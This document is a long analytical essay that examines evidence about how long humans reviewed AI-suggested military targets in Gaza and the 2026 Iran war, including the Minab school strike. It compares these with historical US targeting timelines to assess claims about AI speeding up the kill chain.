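We can infer little from the rate about how long anyone examined a target. If 300 soldiers each worked 12 hours a day and together produced 100 targets a day, they would spend an average of 36 person-hours on each target. This estimate is rough because it combines a staffing figure from 2023 with a target rate from 2021, and the wartime rate may have been several times higher. Still, 100 targets a day would not by itself have forced a large center to hurry.

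People who worked there nevertheless described hurrying. One told +972 Magazine that they followed a checklist, had no time to "delve deep into the target" and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets. A former intelligence officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Neither said how many seconds or minutes a review took.

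Much of the time the Gospel saved was in work done before that review. A former officer told the Washington Post that software had cut a week of work to 30 minutes by searching satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had also wanted to save time on approvals. In a book published under a pen name in 2021, he wrote of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, but said that humans would still decide whether to attack.

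### Reviews before October 2023

Nobody seems to have published an earlier review time to compare with the 20 seconds, which we would need to measure how much review time fell. Abraham's sources called the old process for approving the killing of one person "lengthy". An officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was home. The list then held only a few dozen people.

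The NZ Herald's version of the Washington Post investigation describes the old rules for Israel's target bank, its store of approved targets. Analysts needed at least two independent sources and had to keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each target. These steps would surely have taken more than 20 seconds, but the article doesn't give a figure.

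Colonel Uri, who led the Israeli army's digital transformation unit, came closest to giving a number. Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations* quotes him in July 2023 as saying that work which used to take hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". Those few minutes shouldn't be compared with B.'s 20 seconds, because the colonel seems to have been talking about reviewing schedules from Fire Factory, a program that plans air raids, and not about deciding whether a man belongs to Hamas. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), Fire Factory works with targets that the military has already approved. It calculates bomb loads, assigns aircraft and proposes a schedule.

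Before the war, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but once the war began it also bombed junior members in theirs. The difference between a lengthy investigation of a commander and a 20-second check of a junior member therefore reflects a change in targets as well as a change in speed. The army may still have investigated commanders fairly thoroughly.

A fairer comparison is between reviews of the same kind of suspect, using the same program, a few weeks apart during the war. B. said that officers who used Lavender at first "did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused", but later checked only that the target was a man. Two people told the Washington Post that the army also reduced the human-derived intelligence required to validate Lavender's predictions from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked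 people without any corroboration. So human review of junior suspects very probably got shorter, though there is no way to say by how much.

### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. Its fullest account, IDF (2024), was published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. It describes three human decisions. An analyst independently examines a program's suggestion and the sources behind it. An authorized intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules forbid relying only on the Gospel or Lavender to identify a target and require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

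None of these rules sets a minimum time, and the account gives no average for any of the three decisions. Because it describes what officers must do and B. described what he did, both can be accurate if some units ignored the rules or commanders relaxed them. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found that the two accounts partly agree. The military doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is about what people do after the program's initial assessment.

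One of the denials is hard to believe. The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But the head of Unit 8200's AI center lectured in 2023 about a program that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. Abraham obtained the slides. The program in the lecture might not have been Lavender, but the denial covered any such system. Three people also told the Washington Post that Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants.

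In January 2025, the military gave a more careful response to a New York Times investigation. Three officers had told the newspaper that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. The military replied that it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols (IDF, 2025). It also pointed out that the newspaper had interviewed more than a hundred people. The proportion of interviewees who described the practice doesn't show how common it was, because most of the others may never have worked with Lavender.

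In the same reply, the military conceded that officers could not use some methods of estimating civilian casualties in certain phases of the war. It thus accepted, for those phases, the newspaper's statement that officers "often lacked the time or resources" for them, but it denied breaking the law. Its account implies that officers went without at least one human check because of the pace of the war.

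### What the interviews can establish

No outsider has been able to compare these accounts with the army's records. In July 2024, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that nobody could fully judge the reported claims without full access to the military's systems. The military still allowed no access in 2025, when the same analyst returned to the subject in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025). That paper nevertheless concluded that the military was using AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than to refine it.

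The evidence is strongest that officers approved some men as targets with little or no check beyond their sex. Several of Abraham's sources described this, and a source told the Washington Post that at certain times the army required no other check. Abraham said in the podcast that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources, and often four or five. However, the newspapers' sources may overlap with his, and because they are anonymous, readers can't tell whether two articles quote the same person.

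The evidence for the 20-second figure itself is weaker. B. was recalling his own work months later, and nobody else could confirm his time. He may have rounded it or remembered a typical good day. The range of 3 minutes to 5 hours suggests that many of his colleagues took far longer, at least on other targets. Another Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. That would mean some targets got no human review, so the average time could be almost anywhere between zero and 5 hours.

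B.'s motives appear mixed. He gave the interview partly because he believed that killing so many Palestinians would endanger Israelis in the long run. Yet he also defended Lavender, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He would have been unlikely to say that if he wanted only to discredit the program. He also admitted to something that could get him into legal trouble, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

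Israeli law requires +972 Magazine to submit articles on security matters to a military censor, who can delete passages, and bars the site from revealing what was removed. Its podcast describes officers going through articles paragraph by paragraph over the phone. Because the deletions are secret, readers can't know whether the published account of B.'s work is missing details that would make it look better or worse. The censor's approval also doesn't confirm that what remains is true.

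Later accounts have applied the 20-second figure more broadly than the evidence supports. Within weeks, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers", in the plural. The London Review of Books then wrote that commanders had as little as 20 seconds to approve a bombing. Sylvia cites media reports of a check lasting "under a minute", which probably also come from B. A commander who approves a strike has to weigh the expected civilian deaths, which is a different and harder task than recognizing a man's voice. None of these interviews gives a commander's own estimate of how long that took.

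## Strike counts: what the pace of the 2026 Iran war says about time per target

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign, Operation Epic Fury, Defense One (2026) reported from military fact sheets. By 6 April, the 38th day, the total had passed 13,000, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

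No American officer seems to have said publicly how long he spent reviewing one of these targets, as B. did for Gaza. The public has only the number of targets and the number of days, which give an average number of targets per day but not the time spent reviewing each one.

### One target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one every 4.2 minutes. The military also released running totals. Those for the first ten days appear in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Israel National News and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026), and later ones in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The table shows the pace between successive totals.

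| Period | Total at the end | Targets per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Second 24 hours | 1,250+ | 250 | 5.8 minutes |
| Hour 48 to about hour 100 | Nearly 2,000 | 350 | 4.2 minutes |
| Hour 100 to day 10 | 5,000+ | 510 | 2.8 minutes |
| Days 11 to 13 | About 6,000 | 330 | 4.3 minutes |
| Days 14 to 29 | 11,000+ | 310 | 4.6 minutes |
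| Days 30 to 38 | 13,000+ | 220 | 6.5 minutes |

The military rounded its totals, so these rates are rough, especially the one for the second day. Still, the 86-second figure clearly applies to only a single day. On 5 March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the campaign was "accelerating, not decelerating", according to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). The campaign did speed up for about a week, but only to around half the first day's pace.

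The sharp drop after the first day would make sense if US forces had used up a stock of targets prepared before the war. But commanders may also have used all available forces on the first day to surprise Iran, so the drop is only weak evidence about when anyone reviewed the targets.

### Targets, strikes and bombs

A target in these counts can be as small as one missile launcher or radar, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, so an analyst who has studied an air defense base once may have done most of the work for a dozen targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, Task & Purpose reported. That is about one munition per target, which might mean that the military counted several aiming points in one base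 as separate targets.

Airwars distinguishes between targets, strikes and munitions, because one strike may involve several bombs and one target may take several strikes. Israel announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs in roughly the first five days, while Airwars estimated that Israel hit about 2,000 targets in the first four. By these figures, the daily number of bombs was more than twice the daily number of targets. These units are easy to confuse, and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* refers to 13,000 "airstrikes" on Iran although Stanley, whom it quotes, said 13,000 targets.

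The next table uses the targets that each military declared, as Airwars collected them.

| Campaign | Who struck | Declared targets | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | US and Israel | About 4,000, half of them estimated | First 4 days | 1,000 |
| Iran, 2026 | US alone | 2,000+ | First 4 days | 500 |
| Gaza, 2023 | Israel | 11,000 | First 23 days | 478 |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israel | 1,600 | First day | 1,600 |
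| Iran, 2025 | Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen, 2025 | US | 1,000+ | 52 days | 19 |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | US-led coalition | Just over 3,000 | First 6 months | About 17 |

Airwars found that the United States and Israel together hit about twice as many targets in the first days in Iran as Israel alone hit in the first days in Gaza. The Israeli part of the Iran figure is an estimate that assumes Israel kept up the 500 targets it announced for its first day. The United States alone struck about as many targets a day as Israel did in Gaza, but its average over the full 38 days was lower, at 342. Israel's count for its first day in Lebanon was slightly higher than the roughly 1,500 targets that the two countries together announced for the first day in Iran.

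The contrast with earlier American campaigns is much larger. An average of 342 targets a day is about 18 times the rate in Yemen a year before. Airwars thinks such rates make it likely that AI was feeding the US target lists, and Stanley has confirmed that the military used Maven throughout the Iran campaign. But CENTCOM was already using Maven in 2024, before the Yemen campaign, so the software can't explain the whole difference. The size of the force matters too. According to Israel National News, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft and two aircraft carriers were taking part.

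### How many people were reviewing

The figures of 86 seconds and 4.2 minutes are average gaps between one target and the next, not review times. The time available to review each target depends on how many people shared the work. On the first day, 50 reviewers working 12 hours each would have had 600 hours between them, or 36 minutes per target, while five would have had 3.6 minutes. The military has not published the number of reviewers, so the strike count is consistent with either a careful examination of each target or a quick look.

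General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic targets that emerged during the fighting and that US forces "immediately addressed", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*. That is about 31 percent of the total, or 105 a day. If staff had reviewed all the others in advance, the reviewers on duty would have had far more time for each dynamic target. The table again assumes 12-hour shifts.

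| Targets needing review that day | With 5 reviewers | With 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (everything struck on the first day) | 3.6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 342 (everything struck on an average day) | 10.5 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 105 (dynamic targets on an average day) | 34 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes |

These are upper limits, since reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all examine every target, each gets a third of the time.

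Dynamic targets don't appear at an even rate, either, and as in Ukraine they may soon move out of sight. If Caine's "immediately" is accurate, many of these reviews were probably short because the target might move, and more staff would not have made them longer.

Staff presumably examined the other 9,000 or so targets before the aircraft took off, in some cases long before. Caine said on 2 March that the campaign was the result of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

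Some of the preparation was faster. The military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays Washington Post reporting. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Those reports are compatible with Caine's account if the software mainly chose and ranked targets that people had already studied. If it proposed new ones, people had only hours to check them.

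Settling this requires knowing how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked, what share of targets were dynamic each day, and how many proposals the reviewers rejected. For the older targets, it also requires knowing when someone last checked each one. Apart from Caine's total for dynamic targets, the military doesn't seem to have released any of this.

The available numbers don't support the strongest claims about speed, such as the argument in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight while using AI targeting at machine speed. If every target in Iran had needed two person-hours of review, 342 targets a day would have required 57 people working 12-hour shifts. A force of more than 50,000 could probably find that many people, although training them is harder.

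Summers has a better argument about the kind of judgement involved. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether they should. No fixed rule settles the second question, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against the coalition. More lawyers can check more targets in parallel, but policy judgements are harder to divide up, because whether a day's 300th strike is wise may depend on the other 299.

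### Cooper's assurance and the approval button

In a video on 11 March, when the count stood at more than 5,500, Cooper said that AI tools could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", DefenseScoop reported. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

He did not name the processes, but he had just described how the tools sift through large amounts of data, so he probably meant searching and sorting. If so, the seconds he cited are machine time, and reviewers could have had as much time as before, or more. But he did not say how long the human decisions took, so his assurance would be true whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it at a glance.

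Stanley said that people analyze the situation and apply context and legal intent, and that he wanted people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, according to Breaking Defense. In the same article, a Pentagon spokesperson said Maven at one point used about 20 billion tokens a day, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models read and write. No staff could read more than a tiny part of that, and most of it was probably never meant for a person. But reviewers may depend heavily on what the software includes in its summaries, so giving them more time would help only if they could also open the sources behind those summaries.

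In September, witnesses at a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission questioned whether assurances like Cooper's are enough. Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, and asked whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up the kill chain, it becomes hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike, Oliverio reported.

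Their argument is sound, but it does not show that reviewers in the Iran war had too little time. Oliverio's account of the hearing contains no review times. The witnesses identified what Cooper would have to demonstrate, but he has not published evidence that demonstrates it.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers at the hearing to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. An earlier case suggests the military sometimes can't. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that algorithms had helped identify targets for more than 85 strikes across Iraq and Syria. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked two years later whether AI had played a part in al-Rawi's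 death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those strikes. If the military can't determine whether software proposed a target, it probably doesn't know how long anyone spent checking the proposal.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. In a July letter to Hegseth and Cooper, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 people killed, including about 120 children. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

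The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times reported. By 2026 the school had its own website, but the US target database still held the old description of the site.

In 2019 an American analyst had noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility, but the note never reached the people who needed it. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, investigators found that the two central failures were the missed note and computer systems that did not share information.

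*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cites an American official who said an early military assessment had concluded that the United States was at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported that four months after the attack, the U.S. government had still not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

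Old data is the best-supported explanation. Officials independently gave this explanation to several news organizations, and the satellite images and the school's website are consistent with it. One source told CNN that investigators knew within days how the mistake had happened and that "it was obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

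The evidence on haste is more mixed. The operation began at 9:45 a.m. in Iran (1:15 a.m. Eastern time), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the missile struck at around 10:45, an hour later. Because the site was fixed and the campaign had long been planned, the target was very probably on the list before the first bomb fell. It is unlikely that an officer rushed its approval that morning because he had only 86 seconds for each target.

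Time may well have run short before the war. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that analysts could not update all their information before the strikes began. If comparing an old satellite image with a recent one takes half an hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day and all 13,000 in about two weeks. The full database was surely larger, and the military may not have had 50 suitable analysts to spare. But the entry had been wrong for about ten years, and the warning was almost seven years old. A rush in the last few weeks could explain why nobody caught the error then, but not why it had lasted so long. A US official also told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to KEYT.

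More time for the final review might not have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. To find the mistake, someone had to look for newer evidence, such as a current image or the 2019 note. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. This argument doesn't depend on how long the review took, and it is strong given how much information about the school was public.

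It is still unclear whether AI played a part. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the likely cause was a common kind of human error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI. CENTCOM declined to say whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes.

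Even if the error was human, software could have played a role. Maven could have shown an officer the old entry, which the officer then approved. But planners could have made the same mistake with paper files, and Breaking Defense notes that militaries made errors like this before AI. CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Software is well suited to comparing old and new images of thousands of sites, but it can't find an analyst's note in a database it isn't connected to.

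Cooper ordered a formal inquiry in March. Such inquiries usually include sworn statements or interviews with the people involved (Al-Monitor, 2026), so this one may have established who last examined the site, when, and what information they had. The senators say the investigators submitted their findings in April. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November.

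## Process records: which stages became shorter

The totals from Iran give the number of targets struck but do not show which stages became faster. That requires timing each stage separately, and some of the best published records of this kind come from American air campaigns that predate current AI. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), an Air Force officer's doctoral thesis at MIT, uses headquarters logs and interviews to reconstruct how the Air Force attacked targets that appeared during operations.

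### A Scud alert in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. At 11:46 a.m. on 14 February 1991, an officer at the American air headquarters, on the phone with missile-warning staff, shouted "Scud alert!" Three minutes later she wrote the coordinates on a sticky note and passed it to a colleague, who walked it to the air defense desk. Staff there contacted the crew of an AWACS radar plane, who replied at 12:04 that they would divert four F-16s whose planned target was about 20 minutes from the launch site.

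Getting the coordinates took three minutes, passing them on and finding aircraft took another 15, and the flight may have added up to 20 more. There was little to deliberate about because the missile had already been launched.

Even with faster messages, the hunt might still have failed. Five days earlier, two F-15E crews saw a launch and still couldn't find the launcher. In another case, when General Norman Schwarzkopf's headquarters asked for an attack on a convoy of 75 tanks, its radar picture of them was already hours old. To "get headquarters out of the targeting business", officers then arranged for the radar plane's crew to pass targets to an airborne command post, which passed them to the fighters.

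### Waiting for permission in 1999 and 2001

*Compressing the Kill Chain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003) reports that approving a target during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo took 14 days on average because more than a dozen countries had a say. That figure probably describes fixed targets. Short, the NATO air commander, recalled in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that political leaders approved fixed targets individually but left mobile ones to him. So comparing the 14 days with the minutes that armies now report for moving vehicles would be misleading.

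Attacks on mobile targets had their own delays. Images of Serbian air defenses went from the aircraft to England and then by undersea cable to analysts in California. Kometer reports that getting an answer sometimes took hours. Staff then had to approve the attack. In *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter of the RAND study *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), Lambeth attributes many lost opportunities to cumbersome command arrangements and the need for this approval.

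At first, the pilots who directed attacks on Serbian ground forces could approve their own targets. On 14 April, one of them mistook a column of civilian vehicles for a military one and directed an attack on it. Headquarters tightened the rules, and pilots gradually became so cautious that they asked permission for most targets. The officers who answered these requests usually had only the pilot's description, relayed by radio through another aircraft. They could check it against the rules but could not verify that the pilot had seen correctly.

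On 11 May headquarters did have better evidence than the pilots. Its staff had video from a Predator drone, and they directed two A-10 pilots to a building with soldiers around it and a barn that held armored vehicles. The pilots learned only later why their instructions had been so odd.

By 2001, when the United States attacked the Taliban in Afghanistan, Predator video was available on the headquarters floor in Saudi Arabia. But most attacks on new targets needed permission from CENTCOM in Florida. According to Kometer, getting it was usually the slowest step and sometimes took hours.

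Such delays are hard to interpret, as the second night of the war shows. A Predator was following a convoy that officers believed carried Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. General Tommy Franks, who led CENTCOM, later wrote that he wanted aircraft to hit the convoy in the open but that the air headquarters couldn't arrange it in time. Officers at that headquarters said they had jets 20 miles away and couldn't get permission. A magazine reported that military lawyers had objected to one of the targets, but Franks said his lawyer agreed to all of them. If a lawyer did object, the request was under review for part of the delay, not just waiting for an answer.

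### Two attempts on Saddam Hussein

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Franks drew up a matrix that set out who could approve each kind of target and how much verification it needed. For Scuds in the western desert, an AWACS crew could often direct the attack without asking headquarters.

The two best-documented attacks of that war took very different amounts of time. On 19 March, bombs fell six and a half hours after a tip about Saddam Hussein's location. The strike required a decision by President Bush and a change to the whole war plan, and the aircraft were still on the ground. On 7 April, bombs fell 45 minutes after another tip, according to Kometer. Approval had to go no higher than Franks, and a B-1 bomber was already in the air.

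*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives slightly slower times for the April attack. The sighting came at about 2:00 p.m., the B-1 changed course at 2:48, and by 3:00 there was a crater. Neither author divides the 48 minutes before the bomber turned into checking the tip, waiting for approval and preparing coordinates. Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December, so the fast response did not make up for whatever was wrong with the tip or its timing.

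Kometer found that coordinating one such attack in 2003 took from minutes to hours. The Air Force's stated goal was under 10 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* defines this as the time from a sensor spotting the target until a shooter "locks on to it", so it excludes the weapon's flight time. Aviation Week's later notice, *Kill chain timeline now down to 'single digit minutes'*, reports an Air Force colonel as saying that experience in Iraq and recent tests had shown such times to be possible. He worked on the systems concerned, and "possible" describes the best cases. Still, the Air Force was reporting times under 10 minutes well before the Army's 2020 demonstration at Yuma.

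General Murray's baseline for Yuma fits this history. According to Lacdan, he told reporters that taking tens of minutes from identifying a target to putting rounds on it was probably acceptable in the 1991 and 2003 wars. This is another reason to doubt that the 12 hours Scarlet Dragon took to pass a target in 2020 was the US military's normal speed.

### Working time and queues

The most detailed breakdown from this period comes from a simulation done for the Air Force. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) modeled a target's path through an air operations center. In the sample results, the time from a target's nomination to the release of orders was 8.1 minutes at best, 19.6 on average and 29.4 at worst. The model was based on official procedures, site visits and interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq, so these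 figures are estimates of how the process should run, not wartime measurements.

For each desk, the model counts the minutes a task waits in the queue separately from the minutes someone works on it, which shows when a faster tool doesn't help. If one desk halves its working time but the next is already busy, the targets just wait at the second desk. Newman and colleagues call this "moving the bottleneck". Partly for this reason, their predicted benefit from a program linking several sensors ranged from 18 to 83 percent, depending on the scenario.

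During the 2003 Iraq war, the staff coordinated urgent targets in a program called ADOCS. Each desk turned a box green on a shared screen when it agreed to an attack. Newman and colleagues obtained the program's data from the war and wrote a tool to extract it, but their paper gives no times from it. A green box would show when a desk agreed, but not how long anyone had spent considering the attack.

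### Twenty-five people or two thousand

Kometer's thesis also provides staffing figures for checking the claim that 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. He describes the 2003 cell for urgent targets as a 25-person team. The entire air headquarters had 1,966 people after its commander nearly tripled the staff for the war.

The famous comparison therefore probably sets a cell of 20 people against an entire headquarters. Comparing the two cells would give 20 against 25, a small difference. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) still uses the larger ratio and proposes looking for similar savings in other military work.

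The 2003 records also cast doubt on CSIS's claim that the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven. Kometer reports almost 20,000 aim points in the first month of the 2003 war, or about 660 a day. One target can have several aim points, so the two counts aren't equivalent, but it is still hard to believe that American forces could strike only 100 targets a day before Maven. The tenfold gain may instead be in the number of targets a given staff could prepare.

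Much of the output in 2003 came from work done outside the air headquarters. More than 15,000 missions supported ground troops or searched an assigned area, and people below the air headquarters generally had the authority to attack on those missions. After the first week, most attack aircraft took off without a planned target.

### Stage by stage

The table lists published times for individual stages. The times come from different wars and tasks, so adding them does not give the time for one mission.

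| Stage | Slower time | Faster time | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching images | A week, for one Israeli task | 30 minutes | Software that scans the images |
| Getting exact coordinates | Sometimes hours (1999) | Under a minute from drone images (2003) | Shorter route, better image matching |
| Guiding a pilot's eyes to the target | About 10 minutes by voice | Under a minute, including the attack | Data link |
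| Choosing a weapon | Not published | Seconds at Yuma | Software that ranks weapons |
| Approval | Sometimes hours (2001) | Not published separately | Delegation |
| Clearance of fires | Not published | Not published | Areas cleared in advance |
| Aircraft flight | 20 minutes or more | Close to zero | Aircraft already overhead |
| Shell flight over 25 km | 75 seconds | 75 seconds | Nothing |

AI has probably helped most with the search for targets in images. In 2003 the US military had a single Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, over Iraq, and Kometer reports that it produced more data than its analysts could handle. More sensors would have lengthened the queue of images waiting to be examined. A program that searches every image can shorten that queue, but it also replaces some of the time people used to spend looking, as in Ukraine.

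Moving data had already become much faster without AI. Air Force general Daniel Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine about two training flights after the Kosovo war. British Harrier pilots took about 10 minutes to find their target from spoken directions such as "move so many meters south". F-16 pilots who received their target's position, elevation and description by data link found and attacked it in under a minute. This is one general's memory of two flights with different aircraft and crews, but reading out landmarks plausibly takes longer than sending a position.

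Retyping has been harder to eliminate. In 2003 the link between the Army's artillery program, AFATDS, and the Air Force's planning software passed on only some of the data, so liaison officers typed in the rest. ADOCS users had to copy information from one tab to another, which Kometer says added minutes. Maven has since brought work from eight or nine systems onto one screen. But Andreasen, in his Modern War Institute article on Delta, describes American drone crews in 2026 who report a position by voice or chat, send a screenshot, and wait for someone to type the target into AFATDS. Software may thus have removed retyping at corps headquarters but not at company level.

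In 1991, officers chose a weapon for a new target by plotting on a chart where each aircraft was going and what it carried. Their computer system couldn't show which aircraft were free. By 2003 they could search a timeline of missions on a screen, and Maven now offers a ranked list. Nobody seems to have timed the 1991 process, so the time saved is unknown.

An approved attack could still be delayed while someone passed on the order, and faster approval would not have shortened that delay. In a 2004 exercise, one person relayed approvals from the targeting cell to the AWACS. Kometer saw this take several minutes on many occasions and 20 minutes once.

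Nobody seems to have published measured times for clearance of fires, in combat or at the Army's training centers. *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing Aircraft Capabilities*, a thesis by an Army officer, Rogers, treats keeping weapons and friendly aircraft apart as one factor in choosing between rockets and aircraft. The weapon can affect how long this takes, because a rocket may need a path through busy airspace, while a pilot can steer around other traffic.

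In Iraq, the Marines saved time on clearance by doing part of the check for a whole area before any target appeared. They opened areas fairly close to their own troops where aircraft could attack without a separate check for each target, and aircrews told Kometer that they seldom had to wait. The Army kept strict procedures for every mission in the equivalent area because its commanders wanted to decide where attacks fell and know what they had hit.

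Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors and weapons. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) objects to one of the project's principles. According to UK Defence Journal, it argues that legal and ethical checks can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. This is true of checks that must happen after a target appears. Checks done beforehand can save time, because a pilot who already knows the rules for an area doesn't have to call a lawyer about each truck. But those rules can't establish whether there is a family in a particular truck.

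Better weapons can take longer to prepare. A pilot has to see the target to drop an unguided bomb on it, but a satellite-guided bomb needs the target's exact coordinates, including elevation. In 2003 Air Force officials said that working out these coordinates could take too long if the target was about to move. No published study seems to separate the time a gun crew spends preparing from the time before the order arrives.

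### What the 97 percent estimate implies

Drew Cukor estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If he is right, software that speeds up only the gathering can save at most 97 percent of that time. Before Maven, according to CSIS, gathering data could include collecting printouts from terminals in different places.

If a task took 10 hours under his percentages, 582 minutes went on gathering and 18 on analysis. Suppose software makes the gathering ten times faster. The task now takes 58 + 18 = 76 minutes, almost eight times faster than before, and the analyst still has the full 18 minutes. In general, if gathering speeds up by a factor *s*:

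*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.97/s)*

Faster gathering alone can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. A larger improvement in the same task would mean that people also spent less time on analysis, or that software had taken it over.

The same arithmetic shows why pressure on the analyst may come later. Before the software, skipping the analysis would have saved 18 of 600 minutes, which was hardly worth the risk. Afterwards, those 18 minutes are almost a quarter of the total, so a commander looking for the next saving has a reason to ask whether the analyst needs them.

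Cukor's percentages estimate how analysts spent their working time, not how long a target took to pass through a headquarters or how long a commander took to approve it. They also don't apply to all military planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the 72 hours needed to prepare the daily order for planned air missions, but they say the main obstacle is access to the data, much of which individual units keep in slides and their own spreadsheets.

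### Software, authority and aircraft already overhead

Armies usually introduce new software and new procedures together, so it is hard to tell which saved the time. The two attacks on Saddam help separate these effects because the same headquarters carried them out less than three weeks apart. The interval fell from 390 minutes to between 45 and 60, and new software doesn't explain the reduction. In the second attack, approval came from a lower level and the bomber was already in the air, which probably accounts for most of the difference, although the first attack also took longer because it changed the plan for the war.

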